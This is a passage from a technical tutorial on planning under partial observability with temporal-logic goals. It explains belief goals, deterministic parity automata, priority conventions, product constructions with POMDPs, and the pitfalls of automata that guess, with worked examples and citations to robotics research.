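To find a policy, Xuan and Wang translate the formula into a finite automaton that tracks the drone's progress, and pair the automaton's state with the belief. The drone has to reach a pair whose automaton state is accepting. Only finitely many beliefs can arise from a given starting belief within a fixed number of steps, and the method explores them by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulates 2,000 possible futures up to 20 steps ahead, favouring actions that have often succeeded or that it has rarely tried, and then chooses the action with the best average result. Xuan and Wang prove that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to 0 as the number of simulations grows, provided the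 search looks far enough ahead.

The drone completed the task within 100 steps in 87 of 100 simulated runs, and the successful runs took about 41 steps on average. Four runs timed out, and Xuan and Wang attribute the other nine failures to randomness in the search. A run counted as successful if the drone became 90% sure of the target's position and then landed, whether or not the target was really there.

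Belief goals can also make a robot look for information without a separate reward for doing so. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose sensors work better in light areas than in dark ones. The robot must stay in its starting region until its position estimate is accurate enough, move slowly whenever the estimate is poor, and eventually reach a goal region. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computed an optimal plan for a version of this task in 5.6 seconds, whereas an earlier type of method ran for 204 seconds without finding a valid plan. In the optimal plan, the robot first moves to a brighter part of its starting region, and speeds up towards the goal only after 13 steps,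 when its estimate is good enough. The guarantee of optimality assumes that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, but real measurements will differ from their predictions.

### Truth or confidence

A goal about hidden states can also give an agent a reason to gather information. With the thermometer and the "wait" action, an agent whose goal is to stop directly from A should take many readings before it stops, because each reading can bring its probability of success closer to 1. The belief goal F(b(A) > 0.9 ∧ X e) is easier to achieve. The agent can achieve it with probability 1 by trying new rooms until the first two readings in a room are both warm and then stopping, even though that room is B with probability 1/17.

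This calculation assumes that the agent's model is correct. Suppose the thermometer actually reads "warm" half the time in room B, not 20% of the time as the agent assumes. Two warm readings still raise the agent's calculated belief in A to 0.94, but the real probability is only 0.72. The error also makes the belief goal easier to achieve, since the chance that a room gives two warm readings at the start rises from 34% to about 45%. The same error would mislead an agent with the hidden-state goal, but tests could reveal the problem because stopping in B would count as a failure, whereas under the belief goal it counts as a success. Tumova and colleagues warn that the assumption of a perfect model does not hold in practice.

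A goal that requires complete certainty is less sensitive to errors in the model's probabilities than one that requires 90% confidence, because it depends only on the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability. The agent can be wrongly certain only if the model leaves out a possibility.

Belief goals make most sense when someone will act on the agent's conclusions, as when a rescue team needs to know whether a building is empty. The designer can then use distribution temporal logic to require the agent to be both correct and confident, as in F(a ∧ b(A) > 0.9 ∧ X e). An agent with a faulty model might still stop in the wrong room, but its confidence alone would no longer satisfy the goal.

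## Turning a formula into a deterministic parity automaton

An LTL formula describes a whole infinite run, but a planner has to work step by step. The planner can therefore use a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time and updates its state after each one, so that the state always records the run's progress towards the goal.

### States and priorities

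The automaton has a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ and a priority function p. For each automaton state q and label σ, δ(q, σ) is the single next state. The function p gives each automaton state a priority, which is a non-negative integer. On a run with labels σ₀ σ₁ σ₂ …, the automaton passes through the states q₀, q₁, q₂, …, where qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, σᵢ). It accepts the run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and rejects it otherwise. The automaton is equivalent to a formula if it accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

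The goal G F a, "enter A infinitely often", needs only two automaton states. The automaton moves to "A now", with priority 0, whenever the label contains a, and to "not A", with priority 1, whenever it doesn't. It starts in "not A". On the run (H B H A)^ω its priorities are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ... Priority 0 occurs infinitely often, so the automaton accepts. On H A (H B)^ω priority 0 occurs only once, so the smallest recurring priority is 1 and the automaton rejects.

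With more priorities, a smaller number overrides a larger one. Belly and colleagues suggest thinking of bad events that later good events must override. A recurring 3 is bad, but a recurring 2 overrides it. A recurring 1 overrides both and makes the run bad again, unless 0 also recurs.

Büchi and coBüchi conditions are special cases of the parity condition. Chatterjee and colleagues define a Büchi condition as requiring the run to visit a target set infinitely often, which corresponds to priority 0 on the target and 1 elsewhere. A coBüchi condition requires the run to stay inside the target set from some point on, which corresponds to priority 2 on the target and 1 elsewhere. For example, G F a is a Büchi goal, and F G ¬b ("from some point on, never enter B") is a coBüchi goal. The automaton for F G ¬b has two states, "B now" with priority 1 and "not B" with priority 2.

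Adding 1 to every priority makes the automaton accept exactly the runs it used to reject. For example, the automaton for G F b has priority 0 when b holds and 1 when it doesn't. Raising these to 1 and 2 produces the automaton for F G ¬b, the negation of G F b.

No deterministic automaton with a Büchi condition is equivalent to F G ¬b. Suppose there were one. If it reads only empty labels, it must eventually visit its target set, because a run without any b satisfies the formula. If it then reads b once, followed by only empty labels, it must visit the target set again, because a run with a single b also satisfies the formula. Reading another b after each such visit gives a run with infinitely many b's that visits the target set infinitely often, so the automaton wrongly accepts it. A single type of condition is therefore not enough for all of LTL, whereas the parity condition covers Büchi,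 coBüchi and every mixture of the two.

### An automaton for each pattern

The table gives an automaton for each pattern in the catalogue of goals, and for recurrence with several places.

| Goal | Automaton states and their priorities | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, F T | waiting: 1; done: 0 | 2 |
| Safety, G L | intact: 0; broken: 1 | 2 |
| Reaching while avoiding, ¬O U T | waiting: 1; done: 0; failed: 1 | 3 |
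| Sequencing of n places | fewer than n places done: 1; all n done: 0 | n + 1 |
| Coverage of n places | some place missing: 1; none missing: 0 | 2ⁿ |
| Recurrence, G F S | S now: 0; not S: 1 | 2 |
| Persistence, F G S | S now: 2; not S: 1 | 2 |
| Response, G(p → F q) | nothing pending: 0; response pending: 1 | 2 |
| Recurrence of n places | waiting for a particular place: 1; round complete: 0 | n + 1 |

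For reachability, the automaton moves from "waiting" to "done" at the first label that satisfies T, and stays there. For safety, it moves from "intact" to "broken" at the first label that violates L. Since each automaton eventually stays in one state forever, the priority 0 could just as well be 2. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore treat reachability and safety as special cases of both Büchi and coBüchi conditions.

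Reaching while avoiding needs a third state, because failure is permanent but waiting is not. If a label satisfies both T and O, the automaton for ¬O U T must move to "done", since U requires ¬O only at the steps before T. The stricter goal G ¬O ∧ F T has the same three states, but any label with O leads to "failed", even if the label also satisfies T or comes after "done". Bouton and colleagues let an automaton have no next state for a label that breaks the formula, and add a sink state for such runs later, so published state counts for the same goal can differ by one.

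For sequencing, the automaton counts how many places the agent has visited in the right order. In the two-room world, take F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F e)) and the run H B H A H B E^ω. After each of the first seven labels the count is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The first visit to B doesn't count because it comes before A, but the plain sequencing formula allows it. The stricter formula, which forbids early visits, needs one additional state, "failed", and so does sequencing with an obstacle. In the robotics paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, a robot must visit A, then B, then D while avoiding C. The automaton for this task has five states, the number this construction gives.

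Coverage needs a larger automaton than sequencing, even though it constrains the agent less. The agent may visit the places in any order, so the automaton has to record which ones the agent has visited, and n places have 2ⁿ subsets. The automaton for the three-place coverage goal in the robotics paper therefore has eight states. For ten places, coverage needs 1,024 states, while sequencing needs 11.

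The operator X requires the automaton to record recent labels. For "stop directly from A", F(a ∧ X e), the automaton needs three states: one for when the last label contained a, one for when it did not, and one for "done". If e must come exactly k steps after a, the automaton must record which of the last k labels contained a, which takes 2ᵏ + 1 states. With k = 10, a formula with only two propositions needs 1,025 states.

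The response automaton moves to "response pending" when it reads p without q, and back to "nothing pending" when it reads q. If p never happens, it stays in "nothing pending" and accepts. The agent never has to leave this state, which is how the empty promise discussed earlier appears in the automaton.

### Patrolling two places and avoiding a third

An automaton for G F a ∧ G F b can wait for the two rooms in a fixed order, which is simpler than recording which ones the agent has visited since the last complete round. It starts in "waiting for A", moves to "waiting for B" when it reads a, and moves to "round complete" when it then reads b. From there it starts over.

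This automaton ignores visits to B while it is waiting for A, but it still gives the right answer because G F a ∧ G F b is equivalent to G F(a ∧ F b). The same idea works for any number of places, so visiting ten places infinitely often needs only 11 automaton states. A coverage automaton, which checks that each of the ten is visited at least once, needs 1,024 because it can't ignore a visit that might be the last.

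The goal "keep visiting A and B, and never enter D" adds G ¬d. The automaton needs one new state, "failed", which it enters on reading d and never leaves:

| State | Priority | Reads neither a nor b | Reads a only | Reads b only | Reads a and b | Reads d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | 1 | Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Waiting for A | Round complete | Failed |
| Waiting for B | 1 | Waiting for B | Waiting for B | Round complete | Round complete | Failed |
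| Round complete | 0 | Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Waiting for A | Round complete | Failed |
| Failed | 1 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The last column applies to every label that contains d, and the other columns apply to labels without d. The automaton has four states. Its only priorities are 0 and 1, so its acceptance condition is a Büchi condition.

*Temporal Logic Motion Planning using POMDPs with Parity Objectives* (Svoreňová, Chmelík and colleagues, 2015) uses a goal of this form for a quadrotor that had to keep surveying two opposite corners of a grid without ever hovering directly above an agent moving on the ground. The goal was G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬Detected, and its automaton also had four states.

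Published automata are not always minimal. For two-place recurrence without avoidance, the automaton in the robotics paper by Chatterjee and colleagues has four states, but three are enough.

### Goals that need three priorities

The requirement "never enter D" is sometimes too strict for an agent that cannot see where it is. One test problem in the robotics paper is a grid with hidden traps in one of two arrangements, each with probability 1/2. The agent doesn't know which arrangement it faces. It must visit a goal square infinitely often but enter traps only finitely often, so it may discover the arrangement by stepping on a trap, as long as it eventually stops entering traps.

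Weakening G ¬d to F G ¬d in the patrol formula gives

G F a ∧ G F b ∧ F G ¬d.

Here a state "D now", with priority 1, replaces the permanent state "failed". From "D now" the automaton continues as if it were waiting for A. "Round complete" now has priority 2, and the two waiting states have priority 3. If the agent enters D infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 1 and the automaton rejects the run, however many rounds the agent completes. If the visits to D stop, the automaton accepts exactly when the agent completes infinitely many rounds. Restarting the round after each visit to D can waste progress, but only finitely often in any run that could succeed.

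A space-shuttle problem in the same paper uses these three priorities without a separate automaton. The shuttle has to deliver supplies to two space stations by backing into them to dock, and it bumps into a station if it moves forward while facing it. Travelling has priority 3, a delivery has priority 2 and a bump has priority 1. A shuttle that bumps five times and then delivers forever succeeds, because only 2 and 3 recur. A shuttle that bumps once in every thousand deliveries fails because 1 recurs, and a shuttle that drifts in space forever fails because only 3 recurs.

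These priorities alone would not force the shuttle to serve both stations, because it could keep returning to the nearer one. The model prevents this by recording which station the shuttle visited least recently and counting only deliveries to that station. After each delivery the stations swap roles, so infinitely many deliveries must alternate between them. The patrol automaton is in effect built into the states of the world.

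Simpler goals need fewer priorities. In another problem from the paper, a rover refuels by sampling rocks, some of which are useless. Every state has priority 2, except those where the rover samples a useless rock or runs out of fuel, which have priority 1. This is a coBüchi condition, which allows the rover any finite number of these mistakes.

### What an automaton reveals about a formula

Writing down the automaton forces the designer to decide what happens after every possible label, so it can expose an error that is hard to see in the formula. Take the mission of Fainekos and colleagues that ends with a return to region 1, avoiding regions 2 and 3 on the way:

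F(r₂ ∧ F(r₃ ∧ F(r₄ ∧ ((¬r₂ ∧ ¬r₃) U G r₁)))).

If the regions do not overlap, five automaton states are enough: "waiting for 2", "waiting for 3", "waiting for 4", "returning" and "home". The automaton enters "home" when it reads r₁ while returning. If the robot then leaves region 1, the automaton goes back to "returning", unless the robot has entered region 2 or 3. "Home" has priority 2 and the other states have priority 1, since the robot must eventually stay in region 1 forever.

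If the robot enters region 2 on its way back, the automaton should move to the state "waiting for 4", not to a "failed" state. The robot has already visited regions 2 and 3 in order, and the innermost F can refer to any later visit to region 4, so the robot can go back to region 4 and retry the return journey any number of times. If a single forbidden entry should count as failure, the formula is too weak.

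### Smallest or largest priority

Papers differ on which priority determines whether a run is accepted. Belly and colleagues accept a run if the *largest* priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Their Büchi condition assigns priority 2 to the target set and 1 elsewhere, and their coBüchi condition uses 0 and 1. Asadi and colleagues later studied one of the same classes of POMDPs but used the smallest priority. The meaning of "coBüchi" also varies slightly. Belly and colleagues define the condition by the set that the run must eventually leave for good, while Chatterjee and colleagues define it by the set in which the run must eventually stay.

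Mixing up the conventions can turn an easy goal into an impossible one. Suppose that in the two-room world, room A has priority 2 and every other state has priority 1. If the largest priority decides, the goal is G F a, which the agent achieves with probability 1 by always going on. If the smallest decides, the goal is F G a, which requires the agent to eventually stay in A forever. No strategy can achieve this with probability above 0, because both actions lead out of the room. With the shuttle's priorities, the wrong convention would reject every run in which the shuttle keeps travelling, because priority 3 would always decide.

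Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts one convention to the other. Subtracting the shuttle's priorities from 4 gives 1 for travelling, 2 for a delivery and 3 for a bump, and the largest recurring priority then gives the right answer. This conversion maps the set {1, 2, 3} to itself, and subtracting from 2 does the same for {0, 1, 2}. Results about all goals with one of these sets of priorities therefore hold under either convention.

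Software has to handle four variants, since some tools accept when the deciding priority is odd rather than even. The *Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format*, a common automaton file format, requires each file to state its full acceptance condition. The software library Spot can convert between all four variants, as its *Definitions and examples for parity acceptance* shows. Spot can also minimize the number of priorities in an automaton, which is useful because [the difficulty of a planning problem](#) depends heavily on which priorities its goal needs.

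The HOA format also allows priorities on transitions instead of states, which can make an automaton smaller. With priorities on transitions, the automaton for G F a ∧ G F b needs only the two waiting states. Its transitions have priority 0 if they complete a round and 1 otherwise, so it doesn't need a separate state to mark a completed round.

### The general translation and its cost

Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton. Chatterjee and colleagues and Svoreňová and colleagues both cite constructions by Safra (1988) and Piterman (2006) for this result. The usual method first turns the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices visits the target set infinitely often.

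For F G ¬b, the nondeterministic automaton has two states, "undecided" and "committed", and "committed" is the target state. In "undecided" it can read any label, and on any label without b it may move to "committed". It stays there until it reads b, at which point it has no next state and that attempt ends. The automaton accepts exactly when some attempt lasts forever, which means that the visits to B have stopped.

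We can make this automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in, provided that the acceptance condition also accounts for when attempts end. The set is {undecided, committed} after a label without b and {undecided} after a label with b. A Büchi condition that only requires sets containing "committed" to occur infinitely often would wrongly accept the run (H A H B)^ω, where every attempt ends at the next visit to B. Assigning priority 1 to {undecided} and 2 to {undecided, committed} fixes this and gives the two-state coBüchi automaton for F G ¬b. In general, many attempts can overlap, and tracking which ones are still active requires many more states.

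Bouton and colleagues note that the number of states in a deterministic Rabin automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the number of atomic propositions. A Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one of several pairs of sets, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. Parity automata do not avoid this growth, because any parity condition can be written as a Rabin condition on the same states. Each even priority k gives one pair, which requires k to occur infinitely often and all smaller priorities to occur only finitely often.

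An example shows how a short formula can need so many states. Suppose that n lights are each on or off at every step, and that an alarm sounds once during the run. The lights must then show a combination that they have already shown at an earlier step. If pᵢ means "light i is on" and r means "the alarm is sounding", the formula is

F(¬r ∧ F r ∧ ⋀ᵢ ((pᵢ ∧ G(r → pᵢ)) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ G(r → ¬pᵢ)))),

where ⋀ᵢ means that the condition holds for every light. The formula picks out a step before the alarm and requires each light to be in the same position then as when the alarm sounds. Its length is proportional to n. But a deterministic automaton cannot know in advance which combination will matter, so it has to record the full set of combinations that have appeared. There are 2ⁿ combinations and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. Three lights require at least 256 automaton states, and five require more than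 four billion.

This is rare for practical goals. Bouton and colleagues add that heuristics usually keep the automaton to a reasonable size. The five types of goal that Chatterjee and colleagues tested on robot models needed automata with two to eight states.

Some planners use other automata, such as the limit-deterministic Büchi automata chosen by Zhou and colleagues. These may guess at first but have exactly one next state for each label once they enter the part that contains their target states. The automaton for F G ¬b with the states "undecided" and "committed" becomes one of these if we add a "failed" state to follow "committed" when b occurs. Guessing needs care in planning, however, because [the automaton has to follow a run](#) whose future depends on chance.

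## Combining the model with the automaton

A POMDP produces labels and a parity automaton reads them, so a planner can run the two side by side. The combined system, called the product, is itself a POMDP, but its goal is a parity condition on its states instead of a formula. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) defines the construction for fully observed models, and Chatterjee and colleagues use it for POMDPs.

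### States, transitions and observations

Let L(s) be the label of state s. The product of a model with states S and an automaton with states Q has the following parts:

- Its states are the pairs (s, q), with s from S and q from Q.
- It starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), because the automaton reads the label of the starting state first.
- Its actions are those of the model.
- Action u leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, u)(s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise.
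- The observation in (s, q) is obs(s), exactly as in the model.
- The priority of (s, q) is p(q), the priority of the automaton state.

All the randomness in a transition comes from the model, because once the model has moved to s′, the automaton has exactly one possible next state.

The goal of entering both rooms of the two-room world is F a ∧ F b. Its automaton has the states "neither", "A only", "B only" and "both", with priority 0 for "both" and 1 for the rest. From (H, A only), the action "go" leads to (A, A only) or (B, both), with probability 1/2 each. The agent can reach only 12 of the 16 pairs, since it can't be in room A while the automaton is in "neither" or "B only", or in room B while the automaton is in "neither" or "A only".

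The product has at most |S| · |Q| states, so a small automaton increases the number of states only by a small factor. The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested is a grid with 14,400 states, and its product with a three-state automaton has 43,200.

Some definitions differ in when the automaton reads a label. Bouton and colleagues have it read the label of the state the agent is leaving, so it lags one step behind the model. The same priorities recur under both conventions, but the agent's belief about the automaton at a given moment can differ, so it is best to use only one convention in a program.

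### Why the probabilities agree

Every policy has the same probability of satisfying the formula in the model as of satisfying the parity condition in the product. The proof has four steps.

1. Every run of the model corresponds to exactly one run of the product. To get the product run, feed the labels to the automaton and write its state next to each model state. To go back, delete the automaton states.
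2. Corresponding runs have the same actions and observations. A policy depends only on these, so the same policy works in both systems and chooses the same actions in both.
3. Any finite beginning of a run has the same probability in both systems, because the policy and the model contribute the same factors and the automaton contributes none. For example, an agent that always goes on begins with H, A, H, B with probability 1/4 in the model, and the corresponding product run begins with probability 1/4 too. The probabilities of finite beginnings determine those of all events on infinite runs.
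4. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton accepts its labels, which means that the smallest recurring priority is even. The product has the same priorities, so this is its parity condition.

The equality holds for each policy, so it also holds for the best achievable probability. If a policy satisfies the formula almost surely or with positive probability in the model, it satisfies the parity condition in the same sense in the product. Limit-sure success also carries over. The policy needs the same amount of memory in both.

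Bouton and colleagues state the equality for the highest probability, with a one-to-one mapping between policies. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for rewards. If a reward machine reads labels that the agent can't see, the problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states pair a world state with a machine state.

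In a fully observed model, the product also removes the need for some memory, because the policy can look up the automaton's state. For example, an agent that should enter A at least once and then stop needs only the rule "stop if the automaton has recorded A". In a POMDP, the automaton's state is part of the hidden state, so the agent must infer it instead of looking it up.

### A belief over pairs

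The agent's belief in the product is a probability distribution over pairs. After action u and observation z, the new belief in a pair (s′, q′) with obs(s′) = z is

b′(s′, q′) = Σ b(s, q) · T(s, u)(s′) / Pr(z | b, u),

where the sum covers the pairs (s, q) with δ(q, L(s′)) = q′. This is the ordinary belief update, applied to the product.

The two-room world shows what the belief adds. Suppose the agent has visited two rooms. The four possible sequences are equally likely, and each leaves the automata for coverage and sequencing in a definite state:

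| Rooms visited | Probability | State for coverage, F a ∧ F b | State for sequencing, F(a ∧ F b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/4 | A only | waiting for B |
| A, then B | 1/4 | both | done |
| B, then A | 1/4 | both | waiting for B |
| B, then B | 1/4 | B only | waiting for A |

Back in the hall, the agent is certain of its position but not of its progress. For coverage, it assigns probability 0 to "neither", 1/4 to "A only", 1/4 to "B only" and 1/2 to "both". For sequencing, it assigns 1/4 to "waiting for A", 1/2 to "waiting for B" and 1/4 to "done".

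After k ≥ 1 rooms, coverage fails only if all the rooms were A or all were B. Each of these sequences has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so coverage holds with probability 1 − 2^(1−k). Sequencing fails if all the visits to B come before any visit to A. There are k + 1 such sequences, one for each possible number of visits to B, so "a, later b" holds with probability 1 − (k + 1)/2ᵏ.

| Rooms visited, k | Coverage | Sequencing |
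|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

An agent that should stop once it is 99% sure of success therefore needs eight rooms for coverage and eleven for sequencing.

For the patrol goal G F a ∧ G F b, the agent's belief never becomes more informative. When the agent is in the hall, the automaton requires B next if the last room was A, and A otherwise, so the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each after every room. A round takes four rooms on average. An agent that always goes on completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1, but it never knows how far it has got in the current one.

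Separate beliefs about the model and the automaton are not enough, because their states can be correlated. While the agent is still in its second room, it is in A with probability 1/2, and the coverage automaton is in "A only" with probability 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/8, but the pair (A, A only) has probability 1/4, since "A only" implies that the current room is A.

### When the agent can see the labels

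If the observation always determines the label, the agent can run the automaton itself and always knows its state. The belief then needs to cover only the model's states. With four model states and four automaton states, there are at most 4 · 15 = 60 combinations of a known automaton state and a belief support, compared with 65,535 sets of pairs. (In the two-room world with hidden labels, only eight supports for the coverage goal are reachable.)

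Li and colleagues prove that revealing the labels can also change what is achievable in a POMDP, but not in an MDP. For example, in a POMDP the goal "enter A at least once, and then stop" can be achievable almost surely with visible labels but only limit-surely without them.

A program that lets the policy read the automaton's state directly therefore solves a different and easier problem. For "stop directly from A", a policy that could read the automaton's record of the last label would succeed with probability 1 instead of 1/2.

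Another mistake is to update the belief about the automaton as if each label were an independent random event. Li and colleagues use the example of a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a certain cell containing gold, but the cell contains pyrite. If the robot digs there five times and treats the results as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, that it has found gold. The right figure is still 0.6, because all five digs were in the same cell. A belief over pairs avoids this error because it tracks what the cell might contain together with the progress that would follow. Li and colleagues also propose training a model to predict the automaton's state directly from the whole history.

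Designers may not know the automaton in advance. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) present a method for learning a reward machine when sensors report events unreliably. The agent keeps a belief over the machine's states and uses it to decide when to learn a new machine and when to give itself extra rewards for likely progress. The agent performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents that used recurrent neural networks to remember the past.

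### Automata that guess

The first step of the proof relied on the automaton being deterministic, so that each run of the model had exactly one counterpart. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent chooses the automaton's next state in the usual product. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) defines the agent's actions as pairs (u, q′), where u is an ordinary action and q′ is the automaton's next state.

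This product can never overstate the probability of success, because the automaton has an accepting run only if the labels satisfy the goal. It can understate the probability, however, because a nondeterministic automaton accepts if some sequence of choices works for the whole infinite run, while the agent has to make each choice before it knows how the run will continue.

Schewe and colleagues give a small example without hidden states. A process starts with the label a and then produces either a forever or b forever, and the more likely continuation has probability 2/3. The automaton accepts both continuations, but it must guess which one will follow when it reads the first a. The true probability of acceptance is 1, but the best guess is correct with probability only 2/3. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives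 a more extreme example, an automaton that must keep predicting fair coin flips. It accepts every sequence, but the probability of predicting correctly forever is 0.

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if its product with any finite MDP gives the true highest probability of satisfying the goal. Deterministic automata qualify. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which guess only in their first part, also qualify if they come from the usual constructions, but *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) points out that not every limit-deterministic automaton does. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version that guesses only once, to select the states it will track from then on.

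Guesses are harmless in these cases because, with probability 1, a run of a finite MDP eventually settles in an end component, a set of states that the agent can keep moving around in forever. The agent can see that it has arrived and can wait until then to guess. Planners use Büchi conditions despite this complication because they are simpler than parity conditions and, as Hahn and colleagues note, translate more naturally into rewards.

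### A guess that fails when the state is hidden

The definition of "good for MDPs" assumes that the agent sees the state. A POMDP can break the guarantee, as a short calculation shows. (It follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

Suppose the door locks behind the agent in the two-room world. From the hall, "go" leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each, and the agent then stays in that room forever. The rooms still look the same. The goal is F G a ∨ F G b, "from some point on, always a, or from some point on, always b". Every run satisfies it, so its true probability is 1.

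A limit-deterministic automaton for this goal can start in "undecided" and later jump, without reading a label, to "always a" or "always b", which are both target states. If the automaton then reads a label that violates the condition named by its state, it moves to "failed" and stays there.

Let x be the probability that the agent ever jumps to "always a", and y the probability that it ever jumps to "always b". It can jump only once, so x + y ≤ 1. The observations are the same in both rooms, so x and y don't depend on the room. The agent succeeds if its jump matches the room, which happens with probability x/2 + y/2 ≤ 1/2. Waiting or choosing at random doesn't help. With n locked rooms and n alternatives in the formula, the best probability in the product is 1/n, although the true probability is still 1.

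If the agent could see which room it was in, it would jump to the matching state. A deterministic automaton avoids the problem because it requires no choice. Two states are enough, "watching a" and "watching b". When the current state's label is missing, the automaton switches to the other state, and that transition has priority 1. All other transitions have priority 2. In either locked room, the automaton soon reaches the state for the right label and stays there, so it accepts with probability 1.

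Hidden states cause this failure only when they also hide the labels. If the agent could see every label, it could wait until its history made one of two outcomes, only a from then on or only b from then on, say, 99.9% likely. By Lévy's zero–one law, such a moment comes with probability 1 on runs that satisfy the formula, so the loss can be made as small as desired. Goals about beliefs have an advantage here because their labels are always visible to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) combines a limit-deterministic automaton with the agent's beliefs in this way.

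### The equality of Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues, whose planner uses limit-deterministic automata, state that the highest probability of satisfying a formula φ in the model M equals the highest probability of visiting the target states infinitely often in the product M×:

max Pr(φ in M) = max Pr(G F target in M×).

Whether this is true depends on who chooses the jumps, and in their definition of the product, the agent chooses them. For each automaton state q, the product has an extra action ε_q that moves the automaton to q and leaves the model where it is. When their planner uses ε_q, the action moves every pair in the belief support to automaton state q, so the agent has to make one guess for all the hidden states it might be in, as in the locked rooms. With the automaton above, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 1/2, so the equality does not hold for every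 automaton that their definition allows.

The two sides also allow different policies. On the left, Zhou and colleagues consider deterministic policies based on the belief over the model's states, and on the right, policies based on the belief over pairs. For "enter A at least once, and then stop" in the original two-room world, a policy of the first kind can't keep count of the rooms, so its best probability is 1/2, while a policy of the second kind can and gets as close to 1 as desired. The two sides therefore differ here even with a deterministic automaton. Letting the policies on the left use the whole history fixes this.

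With that correction, the right side can be too low but never too high, so the lower bounds the planner certifies are still valid. However, the best policy in the product may be worse than the best policy in the model.

The problem probably did not affect the paper's experiments. Jumps show up in the reported model sizes as extra transitions. One office model has 60 states and 208 transitions. For the goal of reaching A while avoiding B, the automaton has three states and the product has 624 transitions, exactly three times as many as the model. For F G C, "reach C and stay there", the automaton also has three states, but the product has 684 transitions, and the extra 60 are one jump for each model state. Across all the tests, only the two persistence goals have such extra transitions, and these goals require the agent to guess *when* to commit but not which alternative to commit to.

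### Guessing when and guessing which

Guessing about timing lowers the probability of success much less than guessing between alternatives. Suppose that at each step an alarm the agent can't hear either rings or breaks for good, with probability 1/2 each. If b means "the alarm is ringing", F G ¬b has probability 1. An agent that guesses after n steps that the alarm won't ring again fails only if it rings at the next step, which has probability 2^(−n−1). By waiting longer, the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to 1. The goal is therefore almost-surely achievable in the model but only limit-surely achievable in this product.

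The same argument works for F G ¬b in any POMDP. For any fixed policy, the probability that b never holds after step n rises towards the probability of F G ¬b as n grows. An agent that follows the policy can therefore make its loss in probability as small as desired by committing late enough.

The locked rooms can be handled in the same way, because F G a ∨ F G b is equivalent to F(G a ∨ G b). An automaton can track both alternatives after the jump and drop whichever one fails. The agent then only has to guess when to jump. If it jumps inside the room, it succeeds with probability 1, so the earlier loss came from the choice of automaton rather than the formula.

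This idea extends to every LTL goal. The construction adds one action, "commit", to a deterministic parity automaton. Once the agent commits, the automaton also records the smallest priority it has seen since then. It visits a target state whenever the current priority is even and equals the recorded one. If the agent commits after step n, it succeeds exactly when the smallest priority after that step is even and occurs infinitely often. Every accepted run meets this condition once n is large enough, so the probability of success again approaches the true probability of satisfying the goal as n grows.

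The agent can use "commit" without knowing the automaton's state, because each automaton state moves to its own counterpart. Zhou and colleagues' actions specify a single destination for all states. The construction preserves the highest probability of success but, as in the alarm example, doesn't always preserve success with probability 1. A planner that must establish almost-sure success for a general LTL goal should keep the original parity condition.

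### Choices that follow a rule or a coin flip

Some nondeterministic automata can resolve their choices without help from the agent. In *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2023) study history-deterministic automata, for which a rule can select each next state based on the labels read so far. An agent that can't see the labels can't apply this rule. But if the rule needs only finite memory, the designer can build it into the product, where it reads the true labels. Combining the automaton with its rule gives a deterministic automaton, so the original proof applies.

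*Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini, 2025) also allows the rule to flip coins. The rule must accept every sequence in the automaton's language with probability 1, provided the sequence doesn't depend on the coin flips. One of the paper's automata has to guess the next letter correctly only once and can try again after each wrong guess, so random guessing eventually succeeds with probability 1.

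These automata suit POMDPs if the product makes the coin flips and hides them from the agent. The agent's actions then can't depend on the flips, so the labels can't either, and the condition of Henzinger and colleagues holds. A run that satisfies the formula is accepted with probability 1, and any other run with probability 0. Each policy therefore has the same probability of success in the model and in the product, as with a deterministic automaton.

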